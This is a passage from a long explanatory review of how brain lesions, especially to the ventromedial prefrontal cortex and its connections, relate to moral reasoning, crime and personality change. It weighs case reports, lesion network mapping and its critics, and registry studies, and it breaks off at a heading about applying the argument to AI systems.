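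The effect of age is also hard to separate from the effect of the test. Lloyd and colleagues found ten ways of measuring moral thinking. Studies of age at injury usually scored people's reasons, while studies of the damaged region usually scored their choices. Teenagers with head injuries tend to make much the same choices as their healthy peers but justify them less maturely, so the same group can look nearly normal when scored on choices and impaired when scored on reasons.

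Even studies that used the same picture-based task disagreed. In one, 25 teenagers with mostly mild head injuries reasoned as maturely as healthy teenagers. In another study of 25, only those with moderate or severe injuries had a clear problem. A later study of 43 found less mature reasoning regardless of how severe the injury was.

How much the location of damage matters in childhood is also uncertain. All the patients in the review with very early injuries had frontal damage, so their cases can't show whether early damage elsewhere has the same effects. Taber-Thomas's comparison group suggests that it doesn't, at least for self-serving choices. But Chiasson and colleagues cite a study of 147 children with focal brain damage in which teachers reported a high risk of social problems, and neither the location nor the side of the damage predicted those problems. Teachers' reports cover shyness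 and awkwardness with other children as well as cruelty, so such a broad measure could easily miss an effect specific to the vmPFC.

### Why language recovers better

Young brains often compensate for damage that would be disastrous in an adult. Price and colleagues cite a large group of people with severe damage to the left side of the brain, which normally handles most language. When the injury happened before age five, most of their language developed normally, and only harder tests revealed subtle problems. An adult with the same damage would probably have severe, permanent aphasia.

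One possible reason for the difference is that matching areas on the right side of the brain can take over language when the left side is damaged, but damage to both frontal lobes leaves no healthy counterpart. This explanation may apply to G.K., M.H. and the woman in Iowa, but not to the man in Iowa or B.W., who each had visible damage on only one side. Chiasson and colleagues suggest instead that social abilities depend on widespread networks, which may be harder to reorganize than a function concentrated in one area.

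Anderson's team proposed that the injury damages the means by which children learn social rules. Children pick up much of their language by hearing it, but they learn many social rules through approval and punishment. If punishment no longer affects a child normally, healthy tissue elsewhere in the brain may be able to store the rules but get too little useful feedback to learn them. From the age of three, the woman in Iowa did not respond to discipline, and B.W. often repeated an offence the day after his parents had punished him for it. This explanation fits both cases, but nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

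Some early recovery may also be only apparent. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that deficits may appear only when the brain has matured and social life has become more demanding. A good result at age eight, such as GC's, therefore doesn't guarantee good conduct at 20.

Evidence is mixed on whether early damage generally spares intelligence more than social ability. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier injuries had milder cognitive effects but worse social and moral ones. But Chiasson and colleagues describe a study of 240 patients in which earlier lesions were associated with lower IQs, though still within the average range. The contrast with language may also be partly due to recruitment, if researchers find patients for language studies through their brain damage and patients for conduct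 studies through their bad behaviour.

### What a larger study would need to show

A better study would enrol children as soon as a scan revealed vmPFC damage, before anyone knew how they would behave, and follow them into adulthood. It would compare them with children who had damage elsewhere in the brain and with children who had a serious illness that spared the brain, such as severe asthma. All three groups would take the same tests of intelligence, moral reasoning and behaviour towards others at several ages. Adults with new vmPFC damage would take them too.

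If the vmPFC is needed to acquire values, the children injured there should fall further behind their peers in moral understanding as they grow up, even when their general reasoning develops normally. The gap should persist into adulthood and be larger the earlier the injury, for injuries of similar size. If the children learned to explain why stealing was wrong but kept stealing, their problem would mainly be in using values, as EVR's seems to be.

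Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by explaining moral rules to some of the children step by step, relying less on punishment, and seeing whether their understanding and conduct improved. If so, the damage would have blocked the usual way of learning values but left the children able to learn them another way. Lloyd and colleagues found no study that had tried to improve moral reasoning in people injured during development.

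## Whether values depend on one region, a pathway or a network

Researchers studying the vmPFC recruit patients with damage there, so they learn little about damage elsewhere. Others start from the behaviour, collecting published cases of people who became criminal or violent after a brain injury and then checking where the damage was. If decent conduct depended on one region, most of these people should have damage to it.

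The famous cases involve different parts of the brain. Gage's injury was in the frontal lobes. Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in Texas in 1966, left a note asking for an autopsy, which revealed a small tumour pressing on the amygdala. Journalists speculated that the tumour caused the killings, but according to *Forensic neuropathology* (2026), most experts involved in the case stressed that nobody could establish a link.

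### Where the lesions were

For *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) searched the medical literature and found 40 people who had committed crimes and had a focal lesion visible in a published scan. In 17 cases, the timing suggested that the lesion had played a part, because the patient either had no history of crime before it (15 cases) or stopped offending after treatment (two cases). Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder.

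| Main site of the lesion | Patients |
|---|---|
| Inner surface of the frontal lobes, or orbitofrontal cortex | 9 |
| Inner part of the temporal lobe, or amygdala | 3 |
| Front outer part of the temporal lobe | 3 |
| Upper inner part of the prefrontal cortex | 1 |
| Ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex | 1 |

The vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex were the most common site, but at least seven of the lesions did not reach either. Damage to either region doesn't seem necessary, then, for a person to turn to crime after a brain injury.

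The link in time between the lesions and the antisocial behaviour is weaker than it sounds. Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, reanalysed the same 17 cases and found that the behaviour was recorded an average of nine years after the lesion. Some delay is understandable because some of the patients were injured as children, but many things besides a lesion can change a person in nine years.

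### How lesion network mapping works

Lesions in different places could cause the same symptom by disturbing the same network. A damaged region may stop sending signals that a distant, healthy region needs, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced lesion network mapping as a way to find regions that many scattered lesions might disturb. Darby's team used it as follows:

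1. They traced each patient's lesion from the published scan onto a standard brain.
2. They looked up the traced site in scans of 1,000 healthy people who had lain in a scanner without doing a task. Two places count as functionally connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together (a positive connection), or if one tends to rise as the other falls (a negative one).
3. They marked every voxel with a strong enough connection to the lesion site. This gave one map per patient.
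4. They laid the maps on top of one another and counted, for each voxel, how many of the lesions had a connection to it.
5. They compared the result with maps of 63 lesions that had caused four other syndromes, to find connections typical of the criminal cases.

The method relies on scans of healthy people because hardly any patients have a suitable scan from before the injury. The maps therefore show what each lesion site is normally connected to, not which of the patient's own connections stopped working.

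All 17 lesion sites had positive connections to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 had positive connections to the vmPFC and to the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward. The 63 comparison lesions showed a different pattern of connections. Among the 17 patients, the pattern did not differ between the seven injured before age 18 and the ten injured later, so there is no sign that early damage has worse effects because it involves a different network, although a difference could go undetected in groups this small.

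The finding that all 17 lesions were connected to the orbitofrontal cortex is weaker evidence than it looks. About ten of the lesions were in or close to that area, and neighbouring parts of the brain tend to be active together, so these lesions were almost bound to show a connection. The informative cases are the seven or so lesions elsewhere.

Darby and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the remaining 23 cases, in which the timing was unclear, and got a nearly identical map. Twenty of the 23 were prisoners whose lesions doctors had found by chance.

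To interpret the network, the researchers compared it with regions that are active in healthy people during various tasks. The lesion sites were connected to regions involved in moral decisions, assigning value and working out what other people think, but not to regions involved in empathy or mental control. Nobody tested or scanned the patients for this study, so it isn't known whether the distant regions were malfunctioning or whether the patients made abnormal moral decisions.

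Dugré and Potvin got a much less unified result from the same 17 tracings. They used 143 brain-scan studies of 5,913 people with antisocial behaviour but no brain damage, rather than scans of healthy people. For each lesion, they selected the studies that found unusual activity inside its borders and mapped where else activity was unusual in those studies. No region appeared in more than five of the 17 maps, even with a lenient statistical threshold. The maps fell into four groups, associated with processes such as reading emotion in faces and responding to rewards.

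This shows that the same lesions can look like damage to one network or to several, depending on how researchers define a network. It doesn't directly contradict Darby's finding, which is based on normal connections in healthy people rather than unusual activity in antisocial people. Two lesions could have the same normal connections and still match different sets of studies.

### Two patterns in aggression

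*Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 published cases of people who became aggressive, angry or irritable after a focal lesion, the largest collection so far. Twenty-three lesions were in the frontal lobes and 22 in the temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in even half of the patients. Nineteen lesions were on the right side only, 17 on the left only, and 25 on both sides.

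The connections were less consistent than in the criminal cases, with only 42 of the 61 lesion sites having a positive connection to the vmPFC. Miller and colleagues suspected that they had mixed two kinds of patient, so they used a computer program to sort the maps by similarity.

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14 | 47 |
| Typical connections | Anterior cingulate cortex, upper outer frontal lobes, basal ganglia | vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, front of the temporal lobes, hippocampus, amygdala |
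| Average similarity of the maps (1 = identical) | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Patients with a recorded crime | 5 | 25 |

The average similarity across all 61 maps was 0.24, so the maps within each group are more alike than the full set. Sorting by similarity always produces this result, whether or not the groups exist in nature. Evidence that the groups are real would have to come from a difference that the program did not use to sort them. Two raters who did not know the patients' groups read the case descriptions and found no clear difference between the groups in remorse, impulsiveness, irritability or mood. The case reports were often sketchy, so a difference may have gone unrecorded.

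Other data give some support for the smaller group. Its map resembled an aggression network that the same laboratory had derived from 182 people with head injuries (a correlation of 0.55). It also resembled the maps of lesions that cause akinetic mutism, in which people are awake and not paralysed but hardly move or speak. Miller and colleagues suggest that aggression comes from disturbed motivation in this group and from a loss of inhibition in the larger one.

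Miller's team interprets the larger group's network as evidence of poor self-control, which is hard to reconcile with Darby's explanation. The network closely matches the one Darby's team had linked to making moral decisions and assigning value, but not to mental control. Most of the regions involved take part in many kinds of task, so a map of them can't show whether a patient has lost a value or the ability to act on it.

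### The right uncinate fasciculus

Damage can also cut the fibres between regions. On each side of the brain, a bundle of white matter called the uncinate fasciculus joins the amygdala and the front of the temporal lobe to the orbitofrontal cortex. Many of the lesions occur in these areas, so the bundle might explain why damage at either end has similar effects. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* includes a reconstruction of Gage's injury in which the rod disconnected this bundle and two other sets of frontal connections.

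Kletenik, Filley and colleagues (2025), in *White matter disconnection in acquired criminality*, tested the idea on 17 people who had begun committing crimes after a brain injury. They compared these people's lesions with 706 lesions that had caused other symptoms, such as memory loss or depression. Their summary, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain Injury Could Explain Sudden Criminal Behavior*, describes three analyses. They first laid the lesions over a standard atlas of the brain's fibre bundles, and those linked to crime overlapped the right uncinate fasciculus far more than the others did. They then checked every bundle in the atlas. The right uncinate had the strongest association with crime, followed by the forceps minor, which joins the two frontal lobes. Finally, they analysed all white matter connections without choosing bundles in advance and got the same result. The right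 uncinate was also the main bundle involved when they looked only at violent offenders.

A lesion that overlaps the uncinate has often damaged the cortex at one of its ends as well. This analysis would therefore still implicate the uncinate if damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or amygdala, which it connects, were what changed people's conduct. Patients with cut fibres but intact regions at both ends would help separate the two explanations, as would patients with intact fibres but damage at the ends. The causes of the lesions could also bias the comparison. Among Darby's 17 patients, six had tumours and six had head injuries. The location of a stroke depends on the arteries, so if many of the comparison lesions were strokes, the two sets would differ in location for reasons unrelated to crime.

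Other evidence on the uncinate is mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* lists several studies in which people with psychopathy had less intact fibres in the uncinate, on the right or on both sides. But *Research Review* describes two studies of adolescents with conduct disorder, a pattern of persistent aggression and rule-breaking, in which the uncinate looked more intact than normal. This may be because the uncinate matures too early in these adolescents.

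The link to right-sided damage is also uncertain. A survey of published cases, *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, found that men with the condition usually had damage on the right or on both sides, while most of the women had damage on both. But B.W., the boy who set fires and attacked his father, had a malformation on the left. In Miller's collection, lesions on the left alone were nearly as common as those on the right alone, though it included anger and irritability as well as crime.

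### Fewer patients than it seems

These studies look like four separate confirmations, but they draw on many of the same people.

| Study | Cases | Overlap with Darby's 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Darby and colleagues | 17 + 23 | – |
| Dugré and Potvin | 17 | All 17 |
| Kletenik and colleagues | 17 | Probably most or all |
| Miller and colleagues | 61 | 29 |

Kletenik's and Darby's teams each took 17 cases from the medical literature, and Darby and Fox worked on both studies, so the two samples are probably much the same. If they are identical, the 135 lesions in the table belong to only 72 patients. Miller's 32 new cases are the main independent addition. Of the 47 people in Miller's larger group, 25 had committed crimes, so the group's resemblance to Darby's criminal network comes largely from analyzing the same lesions twice.

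These patients were also not a random sample. Responding to Darby's paper for the Science Media Centre, an expert pointed out that doctors tend to write up single cases only when they find a link between a lesion and the behaviour.

### The dispute over the method

In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a critique of lesion network mapping in *Nature Neuroscience*. More than 200 published studies had used the method by then. Van den Heuvel had noticed that the networks for psychosis, addiction, migraine, insomnia and vertigo all looked alike. When the team placed imaginary lesions at random across the brain, they got essentially the same map, as The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports. Van den Heuvel explains in VU Amsterdam's statement, *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), that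 the method projects every kind of brain change onto the same general properties of one data source.

Some regions, called hubs, are connected to much of the brain. Suppose a hub is connected to 80 per cent of all possible lesion sites and another region, Q, to 20 per cent.

| | Connected to the hub | Connected to Q |
|---|---|---|
| 50 lesions at random sites | 40 | 10 |
| 50 lesions followed by crime | 40 | 30 |

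Q is the region worth reporting, because it is connected to three times as many lesions as chance would produce. The hub is connected to more lesions, 40 of the 50, but any 50 scattered lesions would give that result. A researcher who looked only at the second row would miss this and report that the hub is at the centre of a crime network.

The method's defenders also base their reply on this. Shan Siddiqi and Fox argue that a proper study tests for specificity by comparing the lesions with others that cause different symptoms. This comparison removes the hub and leaves Q. They reanalysed their own data in February 2026, concluded that their maps were specific to each condition, and objected that van den Heuvel's team had not run such tests. Fox conceded that he and his colleagues had never published clear instructions for the whole procedure.

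*'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that van den Heuvel was not persuaded and thinks extra tests cannot fix a method that draws every network from a single set of connections. Other neuroscientists took positions in between. František Váša thinks the critique raised important concerns but did not show that the maps contain no information about particular conditions. He also mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' difficulties after a stroke. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, found in her own work that maps for unrelated conditions show a similar pattern, and she thinks the pattern itself may need explaining.

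Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) published a stricter test in May, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each set of lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' size, shape and degree of overlap, and looked for regions connected to more of the real lesions than the displaced ones. Plausible regions passed this test for three conditions, including the visual cortex for loss of vision and the hippocampus for memory loss. No region passed for migraine, for artificial lesions or for a random mixture of lesions from different conditions. The migraine result is weaker than the other two negative results because it was based on only 11 places where migraine patients have less grey matter.

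This suggests that the method can find something real, but that a published map may still be an artefact. Cui and colleagues did not test the networks for criminal behaviour or aggression, so nobody knows whether they would pass.

The criminal and aggression maps were both tested with the kind of comparison that Siddiqi and Fox recommend. Darby's team used 63 comparison lesions and Miller's used 716. But Cui and colleagues object that a large mixture of unrelated lesions is spread almost at random over the brain. Criminal patients' lesions are mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes, so they would differ from such a mixture even if they had no effect on conduct. A fairer comparison would be with similar patients who did not offend.

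Within the larger group, Miller and colleagues compared the 25 people with a recorded crime to the 22 without one. The lesions of people with a recorded crime had stronger connections to part of the orbitofrontal cortex and the lower temporal lobe. This comparison is more informative than the one with 716 unrelated lesions, but some of the 22 may have committed crimes that their case reports don't mention.

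Lesion network mapping relies on correlations, so even a map that passed every test couldn't show which part of a network produces a symptom, or whether a treatment should excite or suppress that part. In *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, Hirabayashi (2026) explains this limitation and proposes testing the candidate circuits in animals before trying treatments on patients.

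### If the critics are right

The spread of the lesions would not be affected, because researchers read the location of the damage from the patients' own scans before using any data on healthy people's connections. But a person with a harmless lesion may commit a crime because of poverty or drink, and such coincidences would make the relevant damage look more scattered than it is. Publication habits may make it look more concentrated, if doctors are quicker to blame a lesion in a region already known from Gage's case. Still, a single region could explain the findings only if all seven or so of Darby's cases outside the vmPFC and orbitofrontal cortex were coincidences, along with many of Miller's.

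Most of the evidence about the uncinate fasciculus would also hold even if this criticism is correct. Kletenik's first two analyses compare the lesions with an atlas of fibres and do not use functional connections. The third relies on a map of normal connections, so it is more vulnerable to the criticism. The main reasons for doubt about the uncinate are that the sample is small and reused, and that it is hard to separate the effects of damage to a fibre bundle from those of damage to the regions it connects.

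Without lesion network mapping, there would be little reason to believe that the 17 criminal cases share one network, or that the aggressive patients divide into two. The near-identical map from Darby's 23 further cases would not help, because a method that gives everyone much the same map would give it for new cases too.

### What "localized" can mean

Researchers who say that moral conduct is localized may mean different things, and each would imply a different pattern of damage.

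| Conduct depends on | Damage that should change it |
|---|---|
| One region | Damage to that region and nowhere else |
| A pathway | Damage to the fibres, or to the regions at either end |
| A distributed network | Damage to any of several connected regions |
| A bottleneck in a network | Damage to one narrow part, far more than equal damage elsewhere |

The idea that a function depends on one region fits memory fairly well, since all eight patients with damage to both hippocampi in the 1957 report had at least some memory loss. It doesn't fit conduct, because lesions outside the vmPFC can precede the same crimes as lesions inside it, and most people with frontal injuries never become criminals. For conduct, the vmPFC may not even be a single region, since damage to its inner surface and damage further to the side had different effects on how hard patients worked for a stranger.

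A pathway between the orbitofrontal cortex and the temporal lobe explains more of the cases, including those with damage to the amygdala. It doesn't easily explain Miller's smaller group, whose lesions were connected mainly to other regions. A distributed network could explain nearly all the cases, but this is partly because a network can be drawn to include almost any case, since almost any two places in the brain have some connection.

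A function can be spread over much of the brain and still depend on one vulnerable spot, or bottleneck. Sight depends on the eye, the optic nerve and a large area at the back of the brain. Cutting the nerve blinds the eye, even though the nerve only carries signals to the brain. In the same way, a person's knowledge of right and wrong and their feelings for other people could be spread over much of the brain but influence their actions mainly through the vmPFC or the uncinate fasciculus. This would explain why EVR could describe duties so well but had so much trouble fulfilling his own.

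If there is a bottleneck, other routes must partly bypass it, because patients with vmPFC damage still did some work for a stranger. Cutting the optic nerve, by contrast, blinds the eye completely. If the bottleneck idea is right, small lesions that cut the uncinate but spare the cortex at both ends should change conduct more than nearby lesions of the same size. Nobody has tested this properly. A proper test would select patients by their scans, before the researchers knew how they behaved.

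## How often brain damage changes moral conduct, and who recovers

Case reports describe people whose conduct changed, so to find out how fragile moral conduct is, researchers have to study everyone with a certain kind of brain damage and count how many changed. Several groups have done this, although most counted changes in personality, which include anxiety and apathy as well as unkindness.

### Why case reports can't give a rate

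Suppose that 10,000 people survive a focal brain lesion, 2,000 of them with damage to the frontal lobes. These invented figures show what might follow:

| | Frontal damage | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Commit a crime afterwards | 120 (6%) | 80 (1%) |
| Appear in a published case report | 12 | 2 |

Ninety-four per cent of the people with frontal damage committed no crimes. If 1 per cent of similar uninjured people offend over the same period, about 20 of the 120 who did commit crimes would have offended even without the damage. Someone who read only the case reports might think that frontal damage usually leads to crime, because 12 of the 14 published cases had it.

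If crime were ten times as common in both groups but doctors wrote up a tenth of the share they do now, the published cases would look the same. Case reports are therefore compatible with a crime rate of either 6 or 60 per cent.

Studies that start from offenders have the same problem. *Traumatic Brain Injury and Related Antisocial Behavioral Outcomes* cites one in which 64.5 per cent of murderers had signs of frontal lobe dysfunction. Murder is so rare that nearly everyone with such signs might still never kill anyone.

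In *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched for every published case of a previously normal person who became persistently antisocial after a brain lesion, excluding dementia. They found 85, which they consider surprisingly few for such a well-known condition. The list includes EVR, J.S., G.K., M.H., B.W. and the six vmPFC patients from the 2007 dilemma study. One woman, Iowa case 1164, seems to be listed twice.

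The 85 people also differed greatly in how badly they behaved. One man sexually assaulted and murdered a woman. Another felt compelled to "borrow" cars and took about 100. A retired secretary became depressed, dependent and tactless after a stroke.

The survey also cites six reports of patients who did not become antisocial despite extensive damage to both frontal lobes. One describes K.M., who is also among the 85 because he was violent before surgery. Like other case reports, these can't show how often such damage makes a person antisocial.

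### Personality after a focal lesion

The University of Iowa keeps a registry of people with a single, stable brain lesion. A relative rates each patient on 30 characteristics, such as insensitivity and lack of planning, as the patient was before the lesion and as they are now. Ratings go up to 7, and researchers treat 3 or below as normal and 4 as a mild disturbance.

*Iowa Scales of Personality Change* (Barrash, 2024) describes an analysis that sorted 194 of these patients by their current ratings. The patients had lesions in many parts of the brain.

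| Main problem | Patients | Insensitivity | Social inappropriateness | Aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Emotional and social behaviour | 33 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Planning and persistence | 30 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Blunted emotion and low drive | 20 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Distress | 13 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Half of the patients had no marked disturbance. About a third were in the two groups that relatives rated as clearly insensitive, but even these groups showed only mild or normal aggression on average. The analysis used only current ratings, so some of these patients may have been difficult before their lesions.

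In *Lesions in different prefrontal sectors are associated with different types of acquired personality disturbances*, Barrash, Bruss and colleagues (2021) studied 182 patients from the same registry, 46 of whom had vmPFC damage. They adjusted for earlier personality and published their hypotheses before the analysis. As they had predicted, vmPFC damage had the strongest association with emotional and social disturbance, a measure that combined irritability, impatience, insensitivity, inappropriate behaviour and inflexibility.

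The extent of vmPFC damage explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between patients in this measure, and damage to the left vmPFC explained 9 per cent. These figures are low partly because three quarters of the patients had no vmPFC damage. For each tenth of the left vmPFC destroyed, the disturbance score rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. If this relationship holds for larger lesions, losing half of the area would raise the score by about 1.5 standard deviations, a large change. Still, patients with similar lesions can have very different outcomes.

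The study is also good evidence that social behaviour is separable from intelligence. Emotional and social disturbance was not significantly correlated with IQ, memory or a test of mental control. In a sample of 182, even a correlation of about 0.15 would have been significant, so any link is probably weak. Problems with planning and persistence, by contrast, were associated with lower scores on several of these tests.

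### Violence among wounded veterans

The Vietnam Head Injury Study also selected participants by their injury. According to *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence*, the study's registry covered 1,221 American veterans who suffered head injuries between 1967 and 1970. Helicopters took most of the wounded to surgeons within hours, so many survived injuries that would have killed soldiers in earlier wars. The wounds typically came from slow-moving fragments, which left fairly focal damage.

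In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues used the study to compare veterans whose lesions were limited to the frontal lobes with veterans who had other head injuries and with men with no head injury. According to *Neuroimaging and Neurocognitive Correlates of Aggression and Violence in Schizophrenia*, those with frontal lesions tended to show about 10 per cent more aggressive and violent behaviour than either comparison group. The shock of being wounded can't easily explain this difference, but it is much smaller than the case reports suggest. The finding may not apply to women or to people who have never been in combat.

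### Sex and the side of the damage

Most of the 85 people in the survey were men, and damage on one side was usually on the right.

| Side of the damage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Right only | 25 | 1 |
| Left only | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 34 | 14 |

De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues suggest that moral conduct depends mainly on the right side of the brain in men and more equally on both sides in women. Daniel Tranel and colleagues had earlier proposed that the right side matters more in men and the left in women. They compared four matched patients with vmPFC damage on one side. A man with damage on the right and a woman with damage on the left became antisocial, while a man with damage on the left and a woman with damage on the right did not. Four patients who had lost part of one temporal lobe showed the same pattern.

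Only four women in the survey had damage on one side, and three of them came from Tranel's own studies, so the survey hardly tests Tranel's idea independently. The survey may include more men because men are about three times as likely as women to suffer a traumatic brain injury, but that doesn't explain why the men's damage was more often on the right.

Barrash and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with damage to the left vmPFC the best predictor of emotional and social disturbance. Men's scores were about 0.4 standard deviations higher than women's. Separate lesion maps for men and women gave no significant results, probably because the groups were too small. The two studies measured different things, and someone can be irritable and tactless without breaking the law. But a registry that recruits people by their lesions is a better guide to the effects of lesion location than a collection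 of people chosen for their bad behaviour, so the claim that the right side is more important for men's moral conduct is doubtful.

### Head injuries

Traumatic brain injury, which comes from an outside force such as a fall or a car crash, often causes widespread damage. *Personality change after traumatic brain injury* (Burns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and combined the results of 17. It estimates that about 29 per cent of patients develop a secondary personality disorder, a diagnosis for lasting personality changes caused by injury or illness. With broader definitions of personality change, the estimate was 68 per cent. This fell to 43 per cent after adjusting for studies that may have gone unpublished, and rose to 74 per cent when one unusual study was left out.

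Few of these changes are specifically moral. Burns and colleagues listed the signs that researchers had counted as personality change. Irritability or frustration appeared in 21 studies, depression in 17, loss of empathy in three and criminality in one.

Location seems to matter even when the damage is diffuse. *Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* covers 1,027 people with head injuries. Of those with frontal or temporal lobe damage, 52.7 per cent had a personality disorder, compared with 11.0 per cent of the others. Both rates may be unusually high because these people were undergoing forensic assessment. But Burns and colleagues found too few good studies to link particular sites to particular changes.

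*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that estimates of aggression after head injury range from 11 to 96 per cent, partly because some researchers count shouting and others count only assault. Estimates of low empathy are more useful when they include a healthy comparison group. In a study of 89 patients, 60.7 per cent reported low emotional empathy, compared with 31 per cent of a matched healthy group. The patients' low empathy was unrelated to their mental flexibility and verbal ability, which again suggests that concern for others is separable from intelligence. It was also unrelated to the severity of the injury, which could mean that even a minor injury can reduce empathy, or that some patients had little empathy before they were injured.

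The same question arises about crime, since heavy drinkers and risk-takers may have more accidents and commit more offences even without a brain injury. In 2011 Seena Fazel and colleagues used national registers to compare people with brain injuries to the general population and to their uninjured siblings. Siblings share much of their upbringing and many of their genes, so the sibling comparison removes part of the effect of family background.

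*Violent Crime, Epilepsy, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, a commentary on the study, reports that the association between brain injury and violent crime was weaker when injured people were compared with their siblings than with the general population. Family background therefore probably explains part of the difference. The risk remained significantly higher after the researchers adjusted for substance abuse. This makes it more likely that brain injury itself contributes to violence, but the injured sibling might always have been more reckless, and so more likely both to get hurt and to be violent.

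Injured people can have a higher risk of committing a violent crime even if most of them never do. If 2 per cent of uninjured people would commit one, tripling the odds would raise the figure to just under 6 per cent.

### Dementia

Rates of offending are highest in progressive disease. The German review *Delinquentes Verhalten im Rahmen frontotemporaler Demenzen und der Alzheimer-Erkrankung* (Haußmann, Krug and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about half of people with frontotemporal dementia commit an offence during their illness, compared with about a tenth of those with Alzheimer's disease. An offence here means behaviour that breaks the law, and the police never learn about much of it.

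Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease both damage the intellect, so intellectual decline alone can't easily explain a fivefold difference in offending. Haußmann and colleagues attribute offences in frontotemporal dementia mainly to a loss of empathy and inhibition. Offences in Alzheimer's disease are less often violent and result more from cognitive problems. But people with frontotemporal dementia also tend to be younger and fitter, which gives them more opportunity to offend.

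Studies of older offenders report very different rates of dementia. Of 99 people over 60 whom psychiatrists assessed after an arrest, 44 per cent had dementia, but two thirds were dependent on alcohol and four fifths had offended before. In Sweden, where courts mostly order such assessments for serious crimes, 7 per cent of those over 60 had dementia. These percentages depend heavily on whom the courts refer, and they are weak evidence of how likely a person with dementia is to offend.

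Because the damage in frontotemporal dementia keeps spreading, the high rate of offending doesn't mean that a small lesion would have the same effect.

### Changes for the better

Brain damage can also improve a person's character. *When personality changes from bad to good* (2018) describes an Iowa study in which relatives or close friends rated 97 patients with lasting brain damage. Twenty-two patients had changed for the better, 54 for the worse and 21 not at all.

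In *Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event*, King and Manzel (2020) looked for improvement in any of five areas, including social behaviour, irascibility and distress, so some of the 22 may have become calmer or happier without treating other people any better. Improvement was most closely associated with damage to the very front of both frontal lobes and to part of the outer surface of the right lobe.

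The patients who improved had been more disturbed before their lesions. King and Manzel suggest that the damage dampened emotions that had been too strong. Schneider and Koenigs report that, in studies of the wounded Vietnam veterans, those with vmPFC damage had lower rates of depression, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, relatives may have exaggerated how difficult the patients used to be, which would make them seem to have improved. But faulty memories alone wouldn't explain why improvement was associated with damage in particular places.

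### Recovery

Most personality changes after a severe head injury last for years. Burns and colleagues describe three groups of patients whom researchers assessed at least twice:

| Patients at first assessment | Share with changed personality | Share at later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60% after 1 year | 74% after 5 years |
| 44 | 70% after 2 years | Almost the same after 7 years |
| 40 | 80% after 2.5 years | 60% after 10–15 years |

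The increase in the first group may reflect which patients dropped out, so it does not prove that anyone got worse. At one year, 33 of the 55 patients had changed, according to their relatives. At five years, researchers had reports on only 42 patients, of whom about 31 had changed. If two changed patients and 11 unchanged ones had dropped out, the percentage would have risen this much even if every patient had stayed the same between years one and five. Families that are still struggling may be more willing to stay in a study.

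It is also hard to tell which changes last. In a group of 19 patients, 69 per cent thought their personality had changed five years after their injuries, and 80 per cent of their relatives agreed. But patients and relatives hardly agreed on which traits had changed.

A changed personality does not have to ruin a person's life. Burns and colleagues mention two patients whom researchers examined 18 and 60 years after their injuries, the second of whom, like Gage, had been injured by an iron bar. Both still had clear personality changes but were well integrated socially, largely because their families supported them and they did not behave antisocially for long.

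Many patients lose this kind of support. In a British study of 131 couples, 49 per cent had separated or divorced five to eight years after one partner's head injury. A study of 120 patients, some of them more recently injured, found a figure of 25 per cent. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* suggests that isolated patients also lose chances to practise social skills and learn from other people's reactions. Some lasting problems may therefore come partly from loneliness, which might be easier to treat than the lesion.

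There is almost no good evidence about treatment. Burns and colleagues found no drug trials for personality change after head injury, only reports on patients who had taken mood stabilizers, antipsychotics and other medicines. They also found no reports of psychological therapy aimed at such changes. In one study, patients who attended an intensive programme of cognitive training and psychotherapy improved more than a comparison group. One patient improved after 20 sessions of magnetic brain stimulation, but without a comparison, nobody can tell whether the stimulation was responsible.

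The most complete recoveries have followed the removal of something that was disturbing the brain, such as the schoolteacher's tumour. In the survey of 85 cases, a boy who had attacked other children and tried to drop a brick on an adult's head also stopped behaving antisocially after surgery. After a stroke or a wound, there is usually nothing comparable to remove.

### How fragile moral conduct is

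Human moral conduct is fairly robust to brain damage in general. About half of the Iowa patients had no marked personality disturbance after a focal lesion, and many of the others were mainly anxious, apathetic or disorganized. Lasting cruelty or crime is probably much less common, although these studies don't give a precise rate for people with vmPFC damage.

People lose consideration for others more easily when the damage is in the vmPFC. Although this area is a small part of the brain, losing much of it can make an adult noticeably more irritable and insensitive without a matching loss of intelligence. Even among people with vmPFC damage, the lesion's size and position don't explain most of the differences between patients. Their earlier personalities and the support they receive may explain some of the rest, but no study has yet followed enough people from the time of their injury to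 measure how much each matters.

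## The argument from injured brains to AI systems

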